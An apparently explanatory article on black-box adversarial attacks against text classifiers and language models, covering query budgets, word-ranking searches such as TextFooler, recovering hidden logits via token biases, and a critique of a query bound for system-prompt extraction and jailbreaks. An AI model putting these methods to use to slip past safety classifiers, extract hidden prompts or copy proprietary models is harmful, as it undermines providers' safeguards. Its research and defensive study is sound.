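# Black-box adversarial attacks on text models: what access they need and how many queries they use

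## What a text attack does and what it can see

An adversarial attack on a text model changes an input slightly, often by only a word or two, so that the model makes a mistake but a human reader still finds the same meaning. Most research on these attacks concerns text classifiers, which sort texts into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or positive and negative film reviews. The mistakes matter most when a classifier is used as a safeguard. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 experiment in which minor changes got highly toxic phrases past Google's toxic-comment detector.

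The model under attack is called the victim model. A black-box attacker cannot see inside it and has only oracle access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Sending one text and reading the output counts as one query. Queries take time, often cost money and can draw attention, so an attacker usually works within a query budget, the largest number of queries an attack may make for one input. How much an attacker can do within that budget depends heavily on what the outputs contain.

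### From a text to a label

A neural classifier takes a text and computes one raw number for each class. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If the logits for K classes are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by their sum makes the results add up to 1. With two classes the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives each class a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 4.6 gives the leading class 0.99. The label is the class with the highest probability, so reviews that score 0.51 and 0.99 for "positive" get the same label.

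Some commercial services return all of this except the logits. For example, the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows a sample reply from its sentiment classifier with the label "POSITIVE" and scores of about 0.95 for positive, 0.03 for mixed, 0.01 for neutral and 0.01 for negative.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for running attacks, gives the very short film review "Perfect performance by the actor" as its first example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the review positive with a probability of 99%. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" produces an adversarial example, which the same classifier labels negative with a probability that rounds to 100%.

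The attack that found this swap is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented together with a formal definition. For an original text X and a victim model F, an adversarial text X_adv must satisfy

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. The score is a stand-in for human judgement. What Jin and colleagues want is that people give both texts the same label, find the same meaning in them, and find the altered one natural and grammatical.

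The first condition compares two outputs of the victim model, so it can be met even if the original label was wrong. Researchers normally attack only inputs that the victim model classifies correctly, so that a changed label is an error. The attack success rate is the share of those inputs whose label the attack changes. The perturbation rate is the share of an input's words that the attack changes.

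Software can check similarity only roughly, so Jin and colleagues also asked human judges. For film reviews, the judges' labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time, and the judges rated similarity of meaning at 0.91, where 1 means "similar" and 0.5 means "ambiguous". For pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model had to classify, the figures were 85% and 0.86. Some substitutions failed. In one sentence, a man who "shows" the ransom money became one who "testify" the ransom money. Success rates computed by software are therefore probably somewhat too high, although some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between readers.

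### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues build every attack from a goal, a set of allowed changes (which they call a transformation), a set of constraints and a search method. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) organises its survey around the same parts, because many published attacks differ in only one of them.

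What counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack on a classifier needs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label. With only two classes, the two are the same. In translation, the goal can be to plant a chosen phrase in the output. In an example from Roth and colleagues, the attackers wanted an English-to-German system to write "22°C", and it did so when they changed 100 to 102 in the sentence "Save me it's over 100°F".

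The allowed changes can be misspellings, look-alike characters, insertions, deletions or a new word order, but replacing one token with another is by far the most common. The permitted replacements for a word form its candidate set. An attacker can fill this set from a thesaurus, which tends to mix up the senses of a word, or from word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, with words of similar use close together. Ordinary embeddings also put opposites such as "fast" and "slow" close together, so TextFooler and several other attacks use a corrected version that pushes them apart. The attacker can also blank out the word and let a language model fill the gap. These suggestions fit the context, but the attacker has to generate new ones for every text. The attacker normally does all of this on their own computer, without querying the victim model.

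Constraints are necessary because the easiest way to flip a label is to change the meaning. A classifier should change its output when *The movie is great* becomes *The movie is awful*, and *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) uses this pair to show what does not count as a useful adversarial example. Typical constraints require replacement words to have the same part of speech, require the text to pass a grammar checker, set a minimum similarity between the two sentences, or cap the number of changed words. These checks also run locally, but they affect the number of queries. When Jin and colleagues dropped the sentence-similarity check in attacks on BERT with short film reviews, the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131 and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. The similarity of the altered texts also fell, from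 0.65 to 0.58. With the check, TextFooler had fewer acceptable synonyms and changed more words before the label flipped.

The search method chooses which changes to try and in what order. Many word-level attacks split the search into word ranking and synonym selection. Word ranking orders the words of an input by how much each affects the victim model's output, and synonym selection picks one replacement from a word's candidate set. Other attacks, such as those using genetic algorithms, work on many altered versions of the whole text at once. In all of these attacks, the search is the part that sends queries, because the attacker has to try a change on the victim model to learn the change's effect.

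### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes as the input changes. As Roth and colleagues explain, one backward pass through the network is enough to estimate how every possible replacement of every word would change the error. The estimate assumes that the error changes almost linearly near the text and that the other words stay fixed. Neither assumption usually holds, but the search for replacements tends to succeed anyway. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, gives testing against a worst-case adversary as the main reason for studying white-box access.

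With score access, the attacker cannot see the model's internals but gets probabilities or logits in every reply. For practical purposes the two are equivalent. The natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 correspond to a logit difference of about 4.6. Softmax discards only a constant added to all the logits, which doesn't affect the label. Rounding discards more information. A service that rounds to whole percentages reports every probability above 99.5% as 100%.

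With label-only access, the attacker sees only the model's top class. *PivotAttack* (2026) calls this setting the "most restrictive and realistic" one. The main difficulty, according to *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020), is that small changes to a text usually don't change the label.

Some attackers cannot query the victim model at all. Zang and colleagues describe "blind" attacks, which scramble characters at random, add distracting sentences or paraphrase the text, and they report that most have unsatisfactory success rates. An attacker with more resources can use a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the victim. They attack the surrogate with full access to its weights, then send the finished text to the victim model, hoping both make the same mistake. Sometimes the attacker has queried the victim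 model beforehand to train the surrogate. These preparation queries are distinct from test-time queries, which the attacker makes while attacking a particular input.

| Access | What the attacker reads | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Everything the model computes | White-box, gradient-based |
| Score access | A probability or logit for each class | Soft-label, score-based, sometimes grey-box |
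| Label-only access | The top class | Hard-label, decision-based |
| No queries | Nothing | Blind, or transfer-based if the attacker uses a surrogate model |

Researchers disagree about which kind of output an attacker is likely to get. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, motivate a label-only attack by stating that most real-world interfaces give no confidence scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, write that real services often return scores for the few most likely classes. The known examples of dedicated text classifiers favour Suya and colleagues. AWS documents a full set of scores, and *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) names Microsoft Azure and MetaMind as widely used services that return class probabilities.

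General-purpose language models, which many developers now use as classifiers, have by contrast begun to return less information. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, its interface could return the log probability of each output token and a few of the most likely alternatives. A later thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models of the GPT-5 series. Label-only attacks also matter because someone who attacks a finished product sees less than the developer who built it. For example, a comment form may use a classifier that produces detailed scores, but the person submitting a comment learns only whether it appeared.

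Papers use "black-box" and "grey-box" in different ways. Jin and colleagues call TextFooler a black-box attack, although it reads confidence scores. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only final predictions, and they list TextFooler as grey-box. In *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, Ghosh and Rusert (2024) use "black-box" for access to a label and a score, and mention that others call this "grey-box". "Grey-box" also has at least two other meanings. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, it describes an attacker who can use the victim model only while training a generator of adversarial texts. NIST uses it for partial inside knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. A query count for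 a "black-box" attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model returned for each query.

### Budgets, partial replies and the attacker's own data

The content of the reply is only one limit on an attacker. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines three settings for image classifiers that are still a useful reference. It starts with an attacker who can submit any image and read the probability of every class, then adds restrictions taken from real services.

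In the query-limited setting, the attacker still gets all the probabilities but may send only a fixed number of queries. One example was Clarifai's detector of indecent images. Clarifai at the time charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. In the partial-information setting, the attacker gets scores for only the k most likely classes. These scores need not be probabilities or add up to 1, as with Google's Cloud Vision service. In the label-only setting, the attacker gets a ranked list of k labels without scores, as a user of Google Photos did. Text researchers use "label-only" more narrowly, to mean access to the top label alone, which is the same as setting k to 1. With a longer list, the attacker can also see other labels change rank while the top one stays the same.

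Ilyas and colleagues then attacked a standard image classifier in each setting, aiming for a particular wrong class. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. These numbers do not carry over to text, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount and see how the score changes, as they can with a pixel. For a two-class sentiment classifier that returns true probabilities, the partial-information setting is also the same as having all the probabilities, because if the top class has 0.8, the other must have 0.2.

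Limits on the number of queries and on what each reply contains are separate, and an attacker can face both. Guo and colleagues define a problem in which the attacker sees only labels and has a budget of η queries. Within that budget, the attacker looks for the highest-quality altered text that changes the label, with quality judged by fluency and similarity to the original.

Suya and colleagues, who also want evaluations to take account of running time on the attacker's own machine, separate such assumptions more thoroughly. They classified 164 attacks on image classifiers along four dimensions, two of which concern auxiliary data, meaning the data an attacker holds at the start:

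- Query access: whether the attacker can query the victim model before submitting the final input. A malware author may have no way to test a program against the scanner that the target uses.
- Detail of feedback: the top label, scores for the top k classes, or scores for all of them. This matters only if the attacker can send queries.
- Quality of auxiliary data: how far it overlaps with the victim model's training data.
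- Quantity of auxiliary data: whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

An attacker who lacks one kind of information can make up for it with another. For example, an attacker who sees only the victim model's predicted labels can still train a good surrogate model, given plenty of data similar to the victim's training set. An attacker who sees every score but has no data must learn everything from queries.

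An attack that gets more feedback can still perform worse. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to models that return only the top class and its score. With a limit of 100,000 queries, it clearly beat the previous best attack for that setting, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better than both. An attacker can always ignore the score, so the result reflects how little work had gone into that setting. The survey found only one earlier attack designed for it.

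### A review of twenty words

Query counts are easier to follow on a fixed case. Suppose a two-class sentiment classifier labels this review positive:

*The plot is thin and the jokes are tired, but the two leads give warm, honest performances that carry it.*

The review has 20 words. Without sending any queries, the attacker has prepared a candidate set of 10 synonyms for each word, all of which meet the constraints on meaning and grammar. Suppose that replacing "warm" with "cordial", "honest" with "frank" and "carry" with "bear" flips the label to negative, but only if the attacker makes all three replacements. The attacker knows the review and the candidate sets, but has to discover which words to change and which synonyms to use.

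The case is invented, but its proportions are realistic. The film reviews on which Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler average 20 words, and against BERT the attack changed 16.7% of the words, a little over three per review. In one of their printed examples, it made three swaps, changing "contrived" to "engineered", "situations" to "circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". Our example gives every word ten candidates to keep the arithmetic simple, but real candidate sets vary in size. TextFooler starts with up to 50 synonyms for a word and filters them, which leaves some words with many candidates and others with none. Every attack in the library of Morris and colleagues leaves common function words such as "the" unchanged.

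## What a score reveals that a label does not

Suppose the classifier gives the twenty-word review a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and replacing "warm" with "cordial" lowers that to 0.70. In logits, the lead of "positive" over "negative" shrinks from 2.94 to 0.85, a drop of about 70% from changing one word. An attacker with score access sees this drop, while one with label-only access sees "positive" both before and after the swap, just as they would if the swap had no effect.

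The example assumes that the "frank" and "bear" swaps each reduce the lead by 0.5, that their effects add up, and that the other 197 swaps do nothing. Real effects interact, but this simple version is enough to compare the two kinds of access.

| Version of the review | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | Positive |
| "cordial" | 0.70 | Positive |
| "frank" | 0.92 | Positive |
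| "bear" | 0.92 | Positive |
| "cordial" and "frank" | 0.59 | Positive |
| All three | 0.46 | Negative |

With scores, the attacker can query the original, try each of the 200 single swaps, keep the three that lower the probability and combine them, which takes 202 queries. With labels, the attacker learns nothing from single swaps or pairs, because the model labels all 200 single swaps and all 19,000 pairs "positive". Only one of the 1.14 million possible triples flips the label, and trying triples in random order would take about 570,000 queries on average. Replacing all 20 words at once with random candidates takes far fewer queries, because about one such text in 1,000 contains the right three swaps. This is why label-only attacks often begin with a heavily altered text and then undo the changes they don't need.

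### How much one reply can carry

An attacker can learn at most log₂ K bits from a label among K classes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. The limit is 1 bit for two classes, 2 bits for four and just under 10 for a thousand.

Labels reach the ceiling only if every class is equally likely before the reply arrives, and during an attack that is rarely so. If the attacker expects a swap to flip a two-class label with probability q, the reply carries on average

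h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. For q = 0.01 this is 0.08 bits. Most replies merely confirm that the label hasn't changed, which the attacker already expected.

A score can carry more information than a label. A probability given to two decimal places can take 101 values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits, and one given to four decimal places carries at most 13.3 bits. Much of that information may be useless for changing the label. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined models that answer "yes" or "no". The two largest logits contained information about noise in the input, which legitimately affects the answer. Larger sets of top logits also contained information about attributes that had no bearing on the answer.

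Score-based attacks on classifiers ignore most of the information in the scores. TextFooler and many similar attacks mainly choose the change that most lowers the probability of the original class. A targeted attack uses the probability of its target class instead. With two classes, using a single probability loses nothing, but with more it can be misleading. Suppose one swap leaves the original class at 0.50 and two others at 0.49 and 0.01, while another swap leaves them at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. An attack that uses only the original class's probability picks the second swap, although the first comes closer to changing the predicted label.

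Rounding can also hide progress when the classifier is very confident. A swap that cuts the logit lead from 8 to 6 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9975, so an attacker who sees two decimals reads 1.00 both times.

### A proposed rule for the number of queries

If replies differ so much in what they give away, it would be useful to calculate the number of queries from the leak. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a rule of this kind for attacks on large language models. They write T for the property the attacker wants to learn and Z for everything visible in one reply. The leak per query is the mutual information of the two,

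I(Z;T) = E[log₂(p(z,t) / (p(z) p(t)))],

which is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the uncertainty about T. It is zero when the reply has nothing to do with T. When T is a yes-or-no matter, it cannot exceed 1.

Their claimed bound is that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. For attackers who adapt each query to earlier replies, the denominator is the largest leak that any query can produce. According to this formula, halving the leak doubles the number of queries, and so does tightening ε from 1% to 0.01%.

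Kaneko and Baldwin tested the rule on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to extract the system prompt (a developer's hidden instructions to the model), to jailbreak the model (get it to produce content that its safety training should prevent), or to recover articles that the researchers had made it unlearn. In each case the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with its logits, the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all three.

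Two of the attack methods, greedy coordinate gradient and PAIR, were adaptive. Greedy coordinate gradient changes a prompt token by token. Its original form needs gradients from a model's weights, so it is not a natural black-box method. PAIR revises a prompt based on each reply. A non-adaptive method paraphrased a starting prompt until something worked. All attacks stopped at 2,000 queries.

Nobody can compute the mutual information of a free-form reply directly, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to estimate it. They plotted the log of the number of queries against the log of this estimated leak. A slope of −1 means that the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. For paraphrasing, they were between −0.32 and +0.26. Paraphrasing did not use the logits, so returning them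 gave it no advantage.

The paper describes all seven adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, with p-values above 0.05, but its table lists 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This discrepancy hardly matters because the table gives each model's smallest p-value from three tasks, and about one of the 21 tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

Attackers who saw only the model's answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who saw logits needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full written reasoning needed a few dozen.

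### What is wrong with the proof

The theorem is false, but the experiments don't depend on it. Suppose T is the result of a fair coin toss, and the model's reply states it correctly. The reply then leaks exactly 1 bit, and one query is enough for any ε. But the formula gives a minimum of 7 queries for ε = 0.01 and 20 for ε = 0.000001.

Noisy replies don't stop the attack. If each reply is independently correct 90% of the time, it leaks 0.53 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 13 queries for a 1% error rate. A majority vote over five replies to the same query is wrong only 0.86% of the time.

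The mistake lies in how Kaneko and Baldwin use Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how accurately anyone can guess T from incomplete information. For a fair coin and N queries that leak at most I bits each, Fano's inequality gives

h(ε) ≥ 1 − N·I,

with h as defined above. They then note, correctly, that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε). Putting the two together yields N·I > 1 − log₂(1/ε). This is true but empty, because the right-hand side is negative for any ε below one half. The paper concludes instead that N·I ≥ log₂(1/ε), which does not follow. What Fano's inequality does give is

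N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I.

The numerator is 0.92 for ε = 0.01 and 0.99 for ε = 0.001, and it never exceeds 1, so requiring more certainty barely raises this minimum. In the coin example the minimum is one query, which is correct. With the 90% replies it is two, which is valid but well below the five that a majority vote uses.

When T is one of K equally likely possibilities, such as all the strings a system prompt might be, the inequality gives

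N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

Kaneko and Baldwin derive this correctly, then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε). The replacement is valid if K is larger than roughly 2/ε, but for a long secret it discards nearly all of the numerator. For a hidden prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with every string equally likely and ε = 0.01, the full numerator is about 1,643 bits, while log₂(1/ε) is 6.6. The true numerator is lower because real prompts are far more predictable than random strings and the experiments counted a close match as success. Still, the size of the secret matters much more here than the accepted failure rate.

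The proof has another gap when attacks are adaptive, because it assumes that no later reply can leak more, on average, than the best opening query. A model might give a 100-bit key to anyone who sends a 20-bit passphrase, and also answer questions about the passphrase one bit at a time. No opening query would leak much more than 1 bit on average, since a guessed passphrase is almost certainly wrong. But after twenty questions the attacker would know the passphrase, and the twenty-first query would yield 100 bits. A sound version of the proof would need to use the largest leak possible at any stage, given what the attacker has learned by then.

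The term log(1/ε) does belong in a related result about Abraham Wald's sequential test, which Kaneko and Baldwin use to argue that attackers can reach the paper's bound. In this test, an observer repeats a noisy measurement until the evidence passes a threshold. The average number of repetitions grows in proportion to log₂(1/ε)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the observer can tell replies under T = 1 from those under T = 0. The paper's appendix defines the mutual information, I, as this divergence, but the two are different quantities. For the 90% replies, D is 2.54 bits and I is 0.53 bits.

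The empirical pattern still holds. Across seven models and three tasks, the number of queries that adaptive attacks needed was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leak, and access to logits cut that number by about 90%. The corrected bounds also have I in the denominator, so a slope of −1 fits them equally well and is not evidence for log₂(1/ε) in the numerator.

Even the estimated leak is hard to interpret for jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful when a safety classifier flagged the model's response, so success depended only on the response's text. If T is the success of the same response the attacker reads, the text determines T, and logits cannot add to the true mutual information. A higher estimate with logits would then show only that they made the outcome easier for the neural network to predict.

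### Looking for an input that works

Mutual information is well suited to recovering a system prompt, because the attacker is trying to identify a fixed text. Someone attacking a classifier instead wants to find any acceptable text that gets the wrong label.

An information bound can greatly underestimate the number of queries such a search needs. Picking out the one effective triple in the review takes log₂(1,140,000), or about 20 bits, which suggests a minimum of 20 queries at one bit per label. A player of twenty questions can ask questions that halve the remaining possibilities, but the attacker can only submit an altered review. Each review holds one candidate per word, so it tests at most 1,140 triples, a thousandth of the total. In the worst case, the attacker needs at least 1,000 queries to see the label flip.

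Such a bound can also be too high, because an attacker can succeed without learning much. A text prepared on a surrogate model may fool the victim model on the first query, before the attacker has seen any reply. An attacker can also learn for certain that a particular swap fails and still have no adversarial text.

Repeated guessing is a better starting point for a search. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Getting this below ε takes about ln(1/ε)/p tries when p is small. For example, it takes 459 tries when p and ε are both 0.01. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula also contains log(1/ε), but it divides by the leak instead of the chance of success. Scores help the attacker choose which texts to try next, which raises p.

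### What commercial language models return

In late 2026, the large providers' most capable language models mostly return text without token probabilities. When a model does return them and a developer uses it as a classifier, for example by asking it to answer "positive" or "negative", an attacker can use the probability of the answer's first token as a class score.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users of those two models get no probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of the company's interfaces, allows at most 20 alternatives for each token, which is plenty for a classifier with a few classes.

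Models that support log probabilities in principle have not always returned them for alternative tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the log probability of the chosen token, but three produced server errors when the developer requested two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

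Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software library, but they can't get log probabilities that way. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for them, and the corresponding field in the reply is always empty. It also ignores token biases, which are adjustments a user can make to the logits of chosen tokens.

Google promoted access to log probabilities in its Gemini models, then withdrew it. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* showed developers how to read them. In December 2025, Google's *Content generation parameters* still offered them for up to 20 candidates per token, but by July 2026 Google had dropped that section. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user whose code used Gemini as a classifier said the change happened from one day to the next. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in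 *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug. The reply was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was "WAI" ("working as intended"). Reports conflict on the older Gemini 2.5 models. J_Kvt reported that 2.5 Flash still returned probabilities, while a user in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well.

Even if a model that reasons before it answers returned the probability of its final "positive", that probability would depend on the reasoning it had just written as well as on the input. A second run may produce different reasoning, so a score for the input itself would have to average over many runs.

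### Estimating a score that the service hides

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so an attacker without access to the probabilities can estimate them by sending the same text repeatedly and counting the answers. After n replies, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many replies.

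For the review, the number of queries depends on how small a drop the attacker wants to detect. Separating 0.95 from 0.70 by two standard errors takes 17 replies per text. Separating 0.95 from 0.92, the effect of "frank" or "bear", takes about 540. Testing all 200 single swaps that thoroughly would take about 108,000 replies, compared with 200 with score access. An attacker could reduce this by dropping unpromising swaps early, but would still need many queries. The method also fails against a classifier that always returns its top class, because repeating a query always gives the same label.

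The number of requests can be much smaller than the number of replies. OpenAI allows up to 128 replies per request, so 540 replies take five requests, though it charges for the tokens in every reply. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface allows one reply per request.

Where a service offers token biases, an attacker can recover scores with far fewer queries. The service adds a number chosen by the user to a token's logit before it applies softmax. Suppose a language model labels the review and returns only its most likely token, without scores. If the logit for "positive" is 2.94 higher than the logit for "negative", a bias of 2.9 on "negative" leaves the answer unchanged and a bias of 3.0 flips it. The bias at which the answer flips equals the gap between the logits, and the attacker can find it by repeatedly halving the range. Locating it between 0 and 100 to within 0.1 takes 10 queries,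 so scoring all 200 single swaps takes 2,000.

If the interface also returns a few log probabilities, an attacker can read off hidden logits directly. Let R be the most likely token and i a token too unlikely to appear in the list. The attacker adds a large bias B to i, which lifts it into view. Softmax subtracts the same amount L from every logit when it computes log probabilities, so the attacker reads y_R = z_R − L and y_i = z_i + B − L. Subtracting one from the other removes L and leaves

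z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

When the interface shows five tokens, one query measures four hidden logits relative to the reference token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) developed this method, and several for more restricted interfaces, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Recovering logits was a step toward copying the final layer of commercial models. All of the methods below need token biases.

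| What the interface returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five log probabilities | Reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One log probability | Small bias on each hidden token | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Top token only | Binary search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Top token only | Most efficient search | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the probabilities but leaving the biases in place raised the number of queries needed per logit about fifteenfold, from 0.25 to 3.7, but an attacker could still recover the logits.

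Recovering a language model's full output takes many calls, because the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated the number of calls for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the interface returns five log probabilities per reply, a numerically stable method takes 25,000 calls for one complete output. OpenAI's interface at the time returned slightly different numbers when a user repeated a request, and allowing for that raised the estimate to 133,000. For an interface without log probabilities they give 800,000, but they calculated this with a base-10 logarithm. A search that halves the range at each step needs a base-2 logarithm, which gives about 27 steps per token at their precision, or 2.7 million calls.

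An attacker can also recover a language model's full output with fewer calls, because the model computes all its logits from a much shorter internal vector, which has 4,096 numbers in the paper's example. Once the attacker has collected 4,096 independent full outputs, about 4,096 logits from any new output determine the remaining 96,000, and 800 calls are enough to get them. Collecting the initial outputs takes a huge number of calls, however, and an attacker who only wants to compare "positive" with "negative" doesn't need the full output.

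After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the extraction or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning log probabilities for the tokens in a user's prompt. These would have let an attacker collect many outputs from one query. OpenAI still lists token biases from −100 to 100 and log probabilities in its current reference, but warns that support differs between models. Developers who call the model directly can use both settings, but someone attacking a finished product normally can't use either. That attacker can estimate a score only by submitting the same text repeatedly, and only if the product's answers vary.

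## Finding the words worth changing

Most of the 200 single swaps in the twenty-word review change words that hardly affect the classifier. An attacker can first rank the words by influence, using about one query per word, and then use the remaining queries to test synonyms for the most influential ones.

### Deleting one word at a time

The attacker first queries the original text and notes the probability of its label. They then delete the first word, query the remaining text and note the new probability. They put the word back and do the same for each remaining word. The fall in probability when a word is deleted is that word's importance, and the attacker tries to replace words in order of importance.

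Suppose the sentiment classifier returns these scores for the review:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| "warm" | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| "honest" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "performances" | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| "carry" | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Any of 14 other words | 0.95 | 0 |
| "thin" or "tired" | 0.97 | −0.02 |

"Thin" and "tired" have negative importance because the review becomes more positive without them. The ranking is only a rough guide to which swaps will work, since deleting a word and replacing it are different changes. "Performances" ranks above "carry", but none of its ten synonyms helps the attacker, whereas the label flips only after the attacker replaces "carry" with "bear".

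Researchers also use the procedure to explain models' predictions. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) calls it "leave-one-out" and traces it to work from 2016.

TextFooler adds a term for deletions that change the label. Write F_Y(X) for the probability of the original label Y, X∖w for the text without the word w, and Z for the new label if there is one. Jin and colleagues define the importance of w as

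I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

if the label stays the same, and as

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

if it changes to Z. The extra term is the new label's gain in probability.

With two classes, this term has no effect on the order. One class gains what the other loses, so the term doubles the importance of any word whose deletion flips the label, and those words already rank highest. With more classes, the term can change the order. Suppose a news classifier gives three topics probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Deleting "bank" changes them to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and deleting "match" changes them to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. The original topic loses more without "bank" (0.25) than without "match" (0.20). But deleting "match" also changes the label, so the new topic's gain of 0.25 is added to the word's importance, making it 0.45, and TextFooler would try to replace "match" first.

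Some attacks mask words instead of deleting them. *BeamAttack* (2023) uses TextFooler's formula but replaces the word with an unknown-word token. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo, Morris and colleagues found deletion and masking about equally effective. In 12 of 15 comparisons, both did at least as well as ranking by gradients, which requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker who can see the model's scores therefore loses little ranking quality, and the main disadvantage is the number of queries needed.

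Deleting or masking a word damages the sentence. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) object that a fall in confidence might come from this damage and not from the loss of the particular word. The PWWS attack partly avoids this problem by also testing real replacements. It multiplies the effect of masking a word by the largest effect of replacing it with one of its synonyms. For the review, this takes 20 queries with masked words, 200 with synonyms and one with the original text.

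### What ranking costs

Ranking the words in the 20-word review by deletion takes 21 queries, one for the original text and one for each deleted word. A text of n words takes n + 1 queries before the attacker replaces anything. A budget of 100 queries is therefore too small to rank all the words in a 215-word film review.

Jin and colleagues report how many queries TextFooler made against BERT on texts of different lengths. The ranking query counts below are n + 1, where n is the average text length in words.

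| Texts | Average words | Ranking queries | All queries | Share for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 21 | 166 | 13% |
| News summaries | 43 | 44 | 357 | 12% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 153 | 827 | 19% |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 216 | 1,134 | 19% |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 886 | 4,403 | 20% |

The other queries test synonyms. If the victim model is easier to fool, the attacker tests fewer synonyms, so ranking takes a larger share of the queries. Against a simpler convolutional network, TextFooler made only 524 queries per long film review, about 41% of them for ranking. A good ranking also saves queries later, and Yoo and colleagues found that it beat a random order at all but the smallest query budgets.

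Some queries are easy to avoid. TextFooler's published algorithm scores every word and only afterwards discards stop words, the common function words that it never replaces. At least nine of the review's 20 words are stop words: "the" three times, "is", "and", "are", "but", "that" and "it". Discarding them first would save nine queries. *FastWordBug* (2020) extends the idea by using parts of speech to judge which words are likely to matter, and reports far fewer queries.

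### Why ranking needs scores

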